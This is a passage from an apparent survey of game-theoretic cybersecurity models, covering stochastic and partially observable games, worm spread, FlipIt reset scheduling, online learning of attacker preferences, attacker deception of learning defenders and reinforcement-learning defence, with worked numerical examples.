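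The one-sided assumption also simplifies the mathematics. For any fixed plan, the defender's expected payoff plotted against the belief is a straight line. For example, reinstalling the system always gives −2, while leaving it alone gives −10 times the probability of an intruder. The defender chooses the plan with the highest payoff at the current belief, so the best payoff forms a convex curve. Horák and colleagues' algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on this curve and narrows the gap between them at the beliefs that matter most. It came close to the solution in games with more than 4,000 states.

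One-sided games are still at least as hard as planning under uncertainty without an opponent, which is PSPACE-hard, so exact solutions are infeasible for most large networks. Hammar and Alpcan's *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* therefore replaces the continuous range of beliefs with a finite set of representative ones. It computes their values with Shapley's recursion and estimates the values of other beliefs by interpolation. This method reached a nearly optimal answer up to 79% faster than the algorithm from Horák and colleagues. If every belief is treated as its nearest representative, and the true value varies by at most *ε* among beliefs that share a representative, the error is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 10ε when γ is 0.9.

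The number of representative beliefs can still grow very quickly as states are added. Rounding every probability to a multiple of 10% leaves 11 beliefs for two states but about 8.4 million for 18. *Compact Representation of Value Function* (2019) summarizes each belief with fewer numbers. In its test domain, this method handled much larger games with a loss in quality of less than 1%.

Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, converted a one-sided game into one without hidden information and tried the method on a real network. They proved the conversion is sound for only some games and some of the properties a defender might want to check.

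### Spreading malware

A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can infect thousands of computers. Modellers can track the share *I* that is infected, rather than each computer, and let both sides adjust their behaviour continuously, which produces a differential game. Galinkin describes a zero-sum worm model by Khouzani and colleagues that uses equations from the study of epidemics.

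In a simple version, the worm divides its effort between spreading (a share *v*) and doing damage (the rest), while the defender cleans infected machines at a rate *u*. The infection then follows

dI/dt = βvI(1 − I) − uI,

where *β* is how fast the worm can spread. New infections need both an infected machine and an uninfected one, hence the product I(1 − I). Suppose 50 of 1,000 machines have the worm, *β* is 0.5 per hour and the worm puts all its effort into spreading. It infects about 24 new machines in the first hour. Cleaning at a rate of 0.3 removes about 15 in that time, so the infection grows. A rate of 0.6 removes about 30, so it shrinks.

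The attacker wants to maximize, and the defender to minimize, the total over a fixed period of

D(1 − v)I + cu,

where *D* is the rate of damage and *c* the cost of cleaning. Let *λ* be the future cost of a slightly larger infection. In equilibrium:

- the defender cleans at full speed while λI is greater than *c*, and otherwise not at all;
- the worm only spreads while λβ(1 − I) is greater than *D*, and otherwise only does damage.

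Both sides choose extremes because the payoff and the infection equation are linear in *u* and in *v*, so intermediate values never beat the better extreme. As the end approaches, *λ* falls to zero, so the worm always finishes by doing damage. A worm that has done no harm yet may still be spreading. The defender also stops cleaning shortly before the end, but this is a side effect of the fixed deadline and would be bad advice for a company that expects to keep operating afterward.

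In the equation, every infected machine is equally likely to reach every other. This is a fair approximation for a worm that scans the whole internet at random, but a poor one for a worm in an office network divided by firewalls.

### When attacks destroy their targets

A successful attack can also remove a target permanently. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, study a contest in which the state is the set of surviving assets. In each period the defender commits to coverage, and the attacker sees it and strikes one asset. The strike destroys the asset unless it is guarded.

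The game is solved by adding the discounted value of the rest of the contest to each payoff, which turns each period into an ordinary Stackelberg security game. But guarding an asset can then make a strike on it more attractive instead of less. This happens when destroying the asset would lose the attacker more in later periods than it gains now, because the guard ensures that the asset survives.

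Their example has one guard, three assets and two periods.

| Asset | Defender's payoff with guard, without | Attacker's payoff with guard, without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, −6 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 5, −6 | −7, 4 |
| 3 | 6, −1 | −7, 4 |

In a single period, the defender guards asset 1 most often, 38% of the time, and each of the other two 31% of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 0.62. If asset 1 is gone, the defender can divide the time between the other two, and the attacker, who has to strike something, expects to lose 1.5. Destroying asset 1 in the first period therefore lowers the attacker's expected payoff in the second by about 2.12, more than the 1 the attacker gains in the first.

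If both periods count equally, the defender should leave asset 1 unguarded in the first period, guard assets 2 and 3 for 45% of the time each, and keep the guard idle for the remaining 10%. More time at asset 1 would draw the attacker there. More time at asset 3 would drive the attacker away from the target where the defender does best, and more time at asset 2 would change nothing.

The probability that the defender guards asset 1 drops abruptly from 29% to zero as the discount factor rises past 26/55, or about 0.47. So a defender in such a game has to decide how much the future matters before deciding what to protect.

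But the attacker in this game has to strike in every period. Iqbal and colleagues show that if the attacker can decline, the defender in the example goes back to guarding asset 1 and uses the guard fully. They also searched several thousand random games with that option and found none in which guarding an asset made it more attractive. Forced attacks are a reasonable assumption for an army already committed to battle, but most criminals can wait or go elsewhere, so the earlier result probably matters little for ordinary network defence.

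### Unknown odds, uneven timing and large networks

*HackAttack* (Ferragut, Brady and colleagues, 2016) quotes a survey that criticized stochastic security games for assuming that the defender detects every attack, that transition probabilities are fixed in advance and that both sides act synchronously. The survey also criticized most models for scaling poorly to large systems.

Misjudging how often attacks succeed can raise the company's loss by about 40% in the second round of the two-state example. There, an unwatched break-in always succeeds, so the analyst does best to watch the login page 60% of the time, and the company loses 1.2 on average. If an unwatched break-in succeeded only half the time, watching 43% of the time would be best, and the average loss would be 0.86. A company that still chose 60% would lose 1.2, while one that chose 43% when break-ins always succeed would lose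 1.71.

Hammar and Alpcan's method can work without a formula for the probabilities, as long as the defender has a simulator that generates outcomes. This helps when a network is too complicated to describe in equations, but whoever builds the simulator still has to decide how often simulated attacks succeed. A defender could also learn the probabilities from experience, but if the learning rule is fixed, an attacker who knows it can predict how the defender will play and plan around it, as in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025).

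Real attackers and defenders don't take turns. A patch may take five minutes to install, while the attack it would have stopped takes five seconds. In *HackAttack*, two attackers compete for ten computers over 20 rounds, with one action per round for each computer they control. Moves are secret, but a player has a 20% chance of detecting a rival's break-in and always detects being removed from a machine. Ferragut and colleagues used the look-ahead search of chess programs and found that players who know very little about their opponent often do better if they ignore its possible replies. The game handles hidden moves better than timing, because the players still move in a fixed order. Models of a single resource that either side can secretly seize at any moment have no rounds.

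The number of states remains the hardest problem. Twenty machines, each either clean or compromised, have more than a million possible states. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, look for approximate solutions on simulated networks of up to 10,000 devices. As Lin and colleagues did with sensors, they start from a small game and keep adding good responses, which a learning program finds. To save time, a second program first picks out the few devices that seem most important, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

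Lanier and Vorobeychik's method earned the highest average payoff per device at every size they tried, with about twice the payoff of the next best method at 1,000 devices. But the error bars come from only two runs of each method. It is also unclear what the payoffs mean for a defender, because the paper defines the game as zero-sum yet describes averaging the attacker's and the defender's payoffs, which should always give zero.

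They also prove that the total loss from ignoring most devices is at most the largest loss at any one step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With their discount factor of 0.99, the total can be at most 100 times that largest loss. They assume in the proof that the defender can work out the true state of the network from what it sees.

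## How often should a defender reset a system it cannot inspect?

A company that changes a password usually can't tell whether anyone had stolen the old one. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013) point out that reinstalling a server may also destroy the evidence of when a break-in happened. The company therefore has to reset its systems on a schedule, without knowing which resets it needs. The attacker and the defender can each act at any moment, unlike in a stochastic game.

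### The rules of FlipIt

Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) proposed a game for this situation in *FlipIt*. Most of them worked at RSA, a security company that had suffered a serious break-in in 2011. In the game, a defender and an attacker each have a button. Pressing it costs a fixed amount and gives that player control of a single resource until the other player presses. Neither player sees the other press. A player learns who had control only by pressing, and the press is wasted if that player already had it.

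| Resource | Defender's move | Attacker's move |
|---|---|---|
| **Password** | Change it | Crack it or buy it from criminals |
| **Cryptographic key** | Issue a new one | Steal it |
| **Computer** | Reinstall the software | Exploit a flaw or trick a user |

A player's payoff is the share of time it is in control minus the average cost of its moves per unit of time. In the examples below, the unit is a week, so a move with a cost of 2 cancels out the value of two weeks of control.

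### Two regular schedules

Suppose each side moves at regular intervals but starts at a random time that the other doesn't know. The defender resets *a* times a week, and the attacker attacks *b* times a week, with *b* lower than *a*. Resets are then 1/a weeks apart. The attacker moves at most once between two resets, and does so with probability b/a. The attack is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the attacker keeps control for half the interval on average. The attacker therefore has control for b/(2a) of the time, and the defender for

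1 − b/(2a).

If a move costs the defender k0 and the attacker k1, the payoffs are

1 − b/(2a) − k0a for the defender and b/(2a) − k1b for the attacker.

Each attack gains 1/(2a) weeks of control on average and costs k1. If the gain is larger, the attacker should attack more often, and if the cost is larger, the attacker should stop. The attacker is content with a rate between zero and *a* only when the two are equal:

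a = 1/(2k1).

For the defender, a slightly higher *a* reduces the attacker's share at the rate b/(2a²) and adds costs at the rate k0. The defender's payoff is highest where these are equal, so

b = 2k0a² = k0/(2k1²).

This is lower than *a*, as assumed, whenever a reset costs less than an attack. With k0 = 1 and k1 = 2, the defender resets 0.25 times a week, or once every four weeks, and the attacker attacks 0.125 times a week, or once every eight weeks. The defender has control 75% of the time and its resets cost 0.25 a week, so its payoff is 0.5. The attacker has control 25% of the time and its attacks cost 0.25 a week, so its payoff is 0.

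| Cost of a reset, an attack | Resets per week | Attacks per week | Defender's share of time | Defender's payoff, attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 75% | 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 4 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 87.5% | 0.75, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0, 0 |
| 2, 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 25% | 0, 0.5 |

In this game, doubling the cost of an attack from 2 to 4 cuts the attack rate to a quarter, whereas doubling the penalty in the inspection game left the attack rate unchanged. The defender resets half as often, so each successful attacker stays longer and an extra reset does more good. Fewer attacks are then enough to make the resets worth their cost.

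The side that needs more resources for each move ends up with nothing, so van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to reduce the resources a reset takes. One way is to use virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software that staff can restore from a clean copy in minutes.

### Driving the attacker out

At the equilibrium rates, an attack just breaks even. If the defender resets slightly more often than every four weeks, every attack loses money on average, and an attacker who knows this gives up. The defender then keeps control all the time and still spends about 0.25 a week on resets, so its payoff rises from 0.5 to almost 0.75.

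These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because a defender who faces no attacks would save money by resetting less often. The defender has to commit to a reset rate and let the attacker know it, as the leader does in a Stackelberg game. Van Dijk and colleagues show that, among regular schedules, the best commitment is to reset often enough to deter all attacks, provided an attack costs at least 0.54 times as much as a reset. A defender whose resets cost 1.8 times as much as an attack can therefore earn a positive payoff, whereas its payoff in the simultaneous game would be zero.

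### Regular or random timing

If neither side can observe the other's timing, a defender does better with regular resets from a random starting time than with randomly spaced resets at the same average rate. With random gaps, an attack is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one. Suppose the gaps are one week or seven weeks with equal probability, averaging four weeks. Seven in eight attacks then land in a long gap, and attackers keep control for an average of 3.1 weeks, compared with 2 weeks under a regular four-week schedule.

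But many attackers can observe the timing. Someone who uses a stolen password will notice when it stops working. If the resets are regular, the attacker can predict every future reset and attack immediately after each one. A defender who resets every four weeks pays 0.25 a week and has control almost none of the time. Since each attack gives the attacker control for the whole interval rather than half of it, the defender has to reset twice as often to deter this attacker, at a rate above 1/k1, which in the example means more often than every two weeks.

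The defender can instead draw each gap between resets from an exponential distribution. The chance of a reset in the next hour then doesn't depend on when the last one happened, so knowing that time doesn't help the attacker predict the next reset. The attacker's best reply is to attack at regular intervals or not at all, and attacking is no longer worthwhile once the average reset rate reaches 1/k1.

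A regular schedule just above that rate deters the attacker at practically the same cost, but random timing is much safer if the defender slightly misjudges the cost of an attack. Suppose the defender resets 0.45 times a week when deterrence requires 0.5. With regular resets, the defender has control almost none of the time, and its payoff is −0.45. If the gaps between resets are exponentially distributed, the attacker's best reply is to attack about every nine weeks, which leaves the defender in control 75% of the time with a payoff of 0.30.

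Exponential timing still wastes some resets, because it sometimes schedules two in quick succession. Van Dijk and colleagues tried adding a fixed wait before each random gap. In their simulations with attacks twice as expensive as resets, this raised the defender's payoff from 0.5 to 0.72. They left open which distribution of gaps is best and how players should adapt to what they learn during the game. A later program, *QFlip* (2019), uses reinforcement learning to adapt its moves.

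Random timing loses its advantage if the attacker sees every reset as it happens. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, study this kind of attacker and assume that attacks take time to succeed. The attacker does best either to start immediately after a reset or to wait for the next one, so it gains nothing from guessing when resets will come, and making them unpredictable doesn't help the defender. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff prove that regular resets are a best response if the attacker's delays are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If an attack takes one week and the defender resets the system every four weeks, the defender has control at least a quarter of the time.

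### Passwords and keys in dollars

In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to the common policy of changing passwords every 90 days. They estimate that a reset costs $17, based on one company's help-desk calls, and assume that control of an email account is worth $2 a day. If the attacker retakes the account immediately after each reset, the company pays 19 cents a day and gains nothing. If the times between resets are instead random and exponentially distributed, the best average interval depends on what a stolen password costs the attacker, which ranged from $4 to $30 on the black market in 2008.

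| Attacker's cost | Average time between resets | Time between attacks | Company's net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | 35 days | $0.06 |
| $18 | 66 days | 42 days | $0.27 |
| $20 | 10 days | No attacks | $0.30 |
| $30 | 15 days | No attacks | $0.87 |

The recommended interval drops from 66 days to 10 when the attacker's cost rises from $18 to $20, because deterrence then becomes affordable. A company that isn't sure of the attacker's cost should choose the longer interval. Resetting every 66 days on average still earns it about $0.30 a day if the cost is $20, while resetting every 10 days loses it $0.20 a day if the cost is $18.

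In another example, a company has 10,000 keys that protect employees' documents. An attack costs $10,000 and captures every key, each of which earns the attacker $4 a year. The attack therefore takes three months to pay for itself, and replacing the keys slightly more often than that deters an attacker who can time attacks to follow each replacement. At $1 per replacement, this costs the company about $4 per key per year, while a stolen key costs it $200 a year. If the attacker can't observe the replacements, replacing the keys every six months is enough.

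Even a small chance of detecting theft lets the defender wait longer between resets. Suppose the company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the theft of any one key, and all the stolen keys become worthless if it notices. An attacker who takes all 10,000 keys then escapes detection only 37% of the time, and the company can wait 248 days between replacements.

These intervals depend heavily on the attacker's costs and gains. If a spy valued each key at $40 a year instead of $4, the company would have to replace its keys every nine days. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) does not assume that the defender knows the attacker's costs. It studies defenders who learn a schedule from limited feedback. Little evidence existed on how often real attacks happen, and *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) found no earlier research that connected these games to the timing of real incidents.

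FlipIt also assumes that whoever controls the system benefits at a steady rate. This fits a criminal who sends spam from a hijacked computer, but not a thief who copies a customer database in an hour and loses nothing when the company changes the password the next day. Farhang and Grossklags (2016) model an attacker who collects information gradually, so a reset can interrupt the theft partway through.

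### Several systems and limited budgets

A defender with several systems also has to decide whether to reset them together. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, shows that the better choice depends on how many of the systems the attacker needs. Suppose a company replaces each of two keys every four weeks, and an attacker steals both at once. If the company replaces them on the same day, the attacker loses both after two weeks on average. If the schedules are independent, the attacker loses the first key after 1.3 weeks on average and the second after 2.7. Independent schedules are therefore better if the attacker needs both keys, and joint replacement is better if either key is enough.

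Laszka and colleagues also modelled a defender dividing a fixed budget between two systems when the attacker needed both. With regular schedules, the defender did best to reset the system that cost the attacker twice as much to retake 3.4 times as often as the other, which forces the attacker to keep incurring the higher cost. When they looked for an equilibrium by improving each side's strategy in turn, the strategies usually cycled, so there may often be no equilibrium.

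Zhang and colleagues instead treat the systems as independent and limit how often each side can act. Suppose one server is worth 10 a week and takes a week to break into, while another is worth 6 a week and takes two weeks. If the attacker always starts again after a reset, each reset saves 10 on the first server and 12 on the second. A defender who can make only a few resets should therefore start with the less valuable server. Resetting it every two weeks stops every attack on it, but the attacker would then stop targeting it, and the defender would have to reconsider. Zhang and colleagues prove that this contest always has at least one equilibrium, and possibly several, when the length of each attack is fixed.

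Laszka and colleagues mention an extension in which the defender can pay to test a system before resetting it. In the example with costs of 1 and 2, the defender already controls the system before half of its resets. As long as the attacker's behaviour doesn't change, a reliable test would save money if it cost less than half as much as a reset.

### Experiments with people

In *How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game*, Grossklags and Reitter had 456 people play FlipIt online. Each played six rounds of 20 seconds, the first for practice, against a computer that moved at a fixed interval of one to five seconds. Of these players, 305 saw a timeline of all moves up to their own latest one. The other 151 saw only the result of their latest move and had to remember the computer's timing.

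A tied round paid 10 cents. Participants earned about 2 cents more in each successive round, and those with the timeline earned about 2 cents more per round than those without it. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard did slightly better, although without the timeline any such advantage appeared only after some practice. Willingness to take risks made no overall difference, but risk-takers seemed to do better in the last two rounds.

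Since the computer never reacted to its opponent, the experiments can't show whether two people would settle into an equilibrium. The participants were much like an attacker who faces regular password changes and learns when the last one happened. Their earnings rose within two minutes of play, which fits the warning against predictable schedules, though some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the game. Grossklags and Reitter say that longer rounds would be needed to establish how much people learn.

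## Can a defender learn an attacker's aims from repeated attacks?

The best schedule for changing passwords or replacing keys depends on what an attack costs the attacker, which few companies know. The same problem arises with patrols and decoys. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018) point out in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* that a computed defence can only be as good as the model of the game used to compute it. But a defender who is attacked repeatedly can replace some guesses about the attacker with observations.

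### Learning from where the attacker strikes

Suppose the guard with two targets doesn't know what either is worth to the attacker. Each week the guard chooses a new probability of guarding A, and the attacker sees it and strikes the target with the higher expected gain. If A is worth twice as much as B, the attacker switches from A to B once the guard is at A more than two thirds of the time. The guard can find this switching point by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. The attacker strikes A when the probability is 1/2 and B when it is 3/4, so the point lies between them. The guard then tries 5/8, and the attacker strikes A, so the point lies above 5/8. Ten attacks narrow it to within about 0.1 percentage points, which gives a close estimate of the ratio of the two values.

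With more targets, the defender has many switching points to find. The same three researchers showed in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014) that the number of attacks needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022), Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues reduced this growth from roughly cubic to roughly linear in the number of targets, so doubling the targets about doubles the attacks needed instead of multiplying them by eight.

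This kind of search assumes that the same attacker comes back every week, judges the odds correctly and always chooses the better target. If the attacker chooses carelessly even once, the guard can end up searching the wrong half of the range.

### Regret

If the attackers keep changing, there may be no single set of aims to learn. Researchers then judge a learning rule by its regret, which is how much worse the defender did than it would have done with the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight.

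Suppose A and B are each worth 1 and the guard always goes to the target attacked last. An attacker who notices this alternates between the two and succeeds every time. After 100 attacks the guard has lost 100, while a guard who never left A would have lost 50. The regret is 50, and it grows by half a unit per attack. Any other rule without randomness has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows the rule can work out where the guard will be.

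A weighting rule avoids this. The guard starts by giving both targets a weight of 1. After each attack, the guard multiplies the weight of the target that wasn't attacked by 0.79, because standing there would have been a mistake. Each day the guard picks a target at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

| Guard's loss over 100 attacks | Go where the last attack was | Weighting rule | Best fixed choice |
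|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker alternates** | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| **Attacker always strikes A** | At most 1 | 3 | 0 |

With *N* choices, *T* rounds and losses between 0 and 1, a well-tuned weighting rule has an expected regret of at most

√(T ln N / 2),

which is 5.9 in this example. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the rule and the current weights, as long as the day's draw stays secret. Over 10,000 attacks, with a gentler penalty than 0.79, it is 59, or about 0.6% of a target's value per attack. An attacker can therefore exploit the rule a little at first, but the average gain from doing so shrinks towards zero.

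### Many attackers who watch first

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) extended this idea to Stackelberg security games. Each round, the defender commits to coverage, and an attacker of one of *k* known types sees it and attacks the target that gives it the most utility. An adversary chooses the order of types in advance, and the defender doesn't know it. The benchmark is the best single coverage the defender could have used in every round against the same attackers, who might have attacked different targets in response.

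The defender can choose among infinitely many coverages, so a bound containing ln N is useless. Balcan and colleagues showed that only a finite number of these coverages matter. Suppose a hospital's analyst divides the day between watching patient records and watching backups. A thief gains 10 from unwatched records and 5 from unwatched backups, while a gang gains 5 from the records and 10 from the backups. The thief attacks the records if the analyst watches them less than two thirds of the time, and the gang does so if the analyst watches them less than one third of the time.

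| Time spent watching records | Thief attacks | Gang attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | Records | Records |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Records | Backups |
| More than 2/3 | Backups | Backups |

Within each row both targets stay the same, so the hospital's average loss changes linearly with the analyst's time and is lowest at one end of the range. The hospital therefore needs to consider only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If it loses 6 from every successful attack and 70% of intruders are thieves, the best choice is 2/3, with an average loss of 2.6. The analyst's time should be just below 2/3 so that the thief has no reason to switch, which is why Balcan and colleagues use points very close to the ends. With more targets, the ranges become many-sided regions, and the values to consider are their corners.

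The regret depends on what the defender sees after each attack. If it learns the attacker's type, the regret over *T* rounds with *n* targets is at most of the order of

√(T n² k log(nk)).

If it sees only which target the attacker struck, the bound is of the order of

T^(2/3) n k log^(1/3)(nk).

Playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret in the first bound to a tenth, but in the second only to a little over a fifth, because a defender who sees only which target was attacked has to use some rounds as tests. For example, if the analyst splits the day evenly, an attack on the records must come from a thief and an attack on the backups from a gang. Balcan and colleagues proved that *k* well-chosen tests, repeated at random times, are enough to estimate how well every candidate would have done.

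The list of types has to be complete. Balcan and colleagues also constructed a game with unlimited types, in which each attacker does harm unless the coverage falls within a particular interval. Each new interval is one half of the last, and the defender can't tell which half it will be. The defender therefore guesses wrong half the time, and its regret grows by half a unit per round, even though a single coverage would have prevented harm from every attacker in the sequence.

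Computation is also an obstacle, because the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of targets. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a faster method for a defender who can already compute the best commitment against any known mixture of attacker types. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, the method's average regret per round is at most 2√(k/T), where k is the number of types and T is the number of rounds. With four types and 10,000 rounds, that limit is 0.04.

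### Attacks of varying intensity

An intruder who has taken over more machines can strike more targets at once. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which up to *C* attackers arrive each round. Each attacker belongs to one of *K* types and strikes up to *F* targets. All these numbers can change from round to round. The defender and the attackers know one another's payoffs, but the defender doesn't know who is coming or how many targets they will strike.

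In one example, a guard earns 1 for stopping an attack on target 2 and 1/4 for stopping one on target 1, and loses 1/4 whenever an attack succeeds. If the attacker strikes both targets, the guard should stay at target 2. If the attacker strikes only one, the guard does better to spend a third of the time at target 1 and the rest at target 2, which draws the attacker to target 2. An attacker can exploit a guard who always plays what would have worked best so far. In every 13 rounds, the attacker makes ten double attacks and three single ones, and times each single attack for when the guard has just settled at target 2. The guard then earns at most 4.5 per cycle, while either of the first two strategies, played throughout, would have earned 6.75.

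Chen and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the counts of past attacks before choosing the best response to them. If the defender learns each attacker's type and intensity after the round, its expected regret is at most

4CF√(K(F + 1)T).

With one attacker of two possible types striking up to two targets, this is 0.2 per round over 10,000 rounds, where each round's payoff lies between −2 and 2. Over 100 rounds it is nearly 2 per round, so the guarantee is of little use to a defender who faces a few dozen attacks a year.

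If the defender sees only the total number of attacks on each target, a second method still keeps regret proportional to √T, provided the attackers' sequence is fixed before play begins. Balcan and colleagues' bound for similar feedback grew with T^(2/3). Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on √T in general. Other methods can still do better in particular cases. In simulations of the 13-round cycle, an older rule that ignores intensity did better than the noisy one because it happened to settle on one of the two good strategies.

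Each noisy choice requires solving an integer program. With nine targets, three types and up to two targets per attack, solving it took 0.4 seconds on average, while checking all 373,248 combinations of responses took about ten minutes.

### Working back from behaviour to payoffs

These regret results assume that the defender knows what each type of attacker wants and has to learn only who attacks. Inverse game theory infers the payoffs from the attacker's behaviour. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is easier when the attacker makes mistakes.

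Suppose the attacker faces the same coverage many times. A perfectly rational attacker strikes A every time, which reveals that A pays most but nothing about B or C. Now suppose the attacker follows quantal response, a model in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The probability of striking target *j* is then proportional to exp(λv(j)), where v(j) is the expected payoff and *λ* measures how rarely the attacker errs. Taking logarithms gives

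v(i) − v(j) = ln(share of attacks on i / share of attacks on j) / λ.

Wu and colleagues cite a *λ* of 7.6 from experiments, for payoffs between 0 and 1. With that value, if 60% of attacks hit A, 30% hit B and 10% hit C, then A is worth 0.09 more to the attacker than B, and B is worth 0.14 more than C. The defender can recover only these differences, but they are all it needs to predict the attacker's choices. Wu and colleagues prove that a defender with *m* pure strategies can recover these differences by playing *m* suitably chosen mixed strategies, if it sees the exact frequency of each response.

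Real defenders see a limited number of attacks. After 100 attacks, the difference between B and C could plausibly be between 0.05 and 0.24, and halving that range takes four times as many attacks. The defender also has to know *λ*. Wu and colleagues treat it as given, but estimates from the experiments they cite range from 4 to 16. If *λ* were 4, the estimated differences would be almost twice as large.

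In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) apply a similar idea to computer logs from real attacks. Their program traces which processes and files the intruder touched and matches the pattern to actions such as downloading a tool, gaining administrator rights or deleting evidence. They assume that the intruder was maximizing a weighted sum of six features, including impact, sophistication and the avoidance of detection, and the program finds the weights that best explain the sequence of actions. They found that attackers' preferences tended to stay the same when their tools differed, which could help identify a group that has changed its software.

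Nobody knew the attackers' true preferences, so Shinde and Doshi checked whether two inference methods agreed. Agreement is weak evidence because both methods use the same six features. For example, stealing data counts as a sign that the intruder likes to stay for a long time, so both methods could be wrong about a thief who copies a database and leaves at once.

### Attackers who mislead the learner

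An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can pretend to have different aims. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes the simplest way to do this, which is to behave consistently like an attacker of another type.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B.

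| | Guard's time at A, B | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker behaves honestly** | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Attacker pretends A is worth 1** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The defender cannot detect the pretence, because an attacker who really valued both targets at 1 would behave the same way. Low regret does not protect the defender either. An even split is the best fixed strategy against the behaviour the defender sees, so its regret is zero even though it loses twice as much as it needs to.

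Gan and colleagues prove that in security games the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to play its minimax strategy, which the defender could have computed without observing any attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in any Stackelberg game with finitely many strategies, a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can quickly compute an optimal or near-optimal deception. In one example, a follower who would get 0.1 by behaving honestly can get almost 1.

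Pretending reduces the attacker's gains while the defender is learning, though. If the guard tests the attacker by spending 60% of the time at A, an honest attacker strikes A and gains 1.2 on average, while a pretender has to strike B and gains 0.6. Pretending is worthwhile only if the attacker expects to return often enough after the defender has finished learning to make up for this loss.

The defender can respond by committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. Suppose the guard spends only 49% of the time at B whenever the learned strategy is an even split. An attacker who pretends to value the targets equally must then strike B to keep up the pretence, and gains about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. But cutting B's coverage by one percentage point whatever the defender learns would encourage a different lie. If the attacker pretended that A was worth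 99, the guard would never visit B, and the attacker could gain 1 there every time. The defender therefore has to consider all the possible lies together. Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm that does this for a finite list of attacker types and leaves none of them with a reason to lie. In their simulations on random games, ignoring manipulation usually reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. The loss was much larger when the list included a type whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses, because that is the type most worth imitating.

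The defender can also learn slowly. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the attacker discounts future payoffs by a factor *γ* per round. If the defender waits *D* rounds before using any observation, the attacker never gives up more than

γ^D / (1 − γ)

in a round to mislead it, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With *γ* at 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds brings this down to about 0.05. The defender can then use a learning method that tolerates small departures from the best response, and its regret still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A patient attacker makes this much harder. With *γ* at 0.99, the same protection takes a delay of about 760 rounds, which is more than 14 years for a company attacked once a week.

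### Practising on simulated networks

A defender that can't afford to learn from real attacks can practise on simulated ones. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher totals. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

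Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where *r* is the reward, *s′* the new state, *γ* the discount factor and *α* the size of the adjustment, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. Suppose the program values reinstalling a suspect laptop at −15. It tries this, pays 2 for the lost work and reaches a state it values at −10. With *γ* at 0.9, the new evidence points to −2 − 9 = −11, so with *α* at 0.1 the estimate rises to −14.6. On large networks a neural network replaces the table of estimates, because there are too many states to list.

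A program learning to defend has to practice against simulated attacks because it needs so many of them. At one real attack a week, 100,000 attacks would take more than 1,900 years. If the simulated attacker follows a fixed script, the program learns to beat that script and may fail against anything else. One remedy is to train the attacker as well and keep adding each side's new strategies to the game.

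How well a defence learned this way works on a real network depends on how closely the simulator matches that network. Suppose a simulated alarm goes off on 70% of days with an intruder and 10% of days without, and an intruder is present on 10% of days. An alarm then means a 44% chance of an intruder. If reinstalling means a loss of 2 and leaving an intruder in place means a loss of 10, the program learns to reinstall after every alarm. But if the alarm on the real network goes off on 50% of days without an intruder, the chance of an intruder after an alarm is only 13%. Reinstalling then means a loss of 2 to prevent an average loss of about 1.3, so the defender would do better to ignore the alarm. Counting false alarms on the real network for a few weeks would reveal the mistake, but more training in the same simulator would not.

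## When do attackers join forces, and how do they share the gains?

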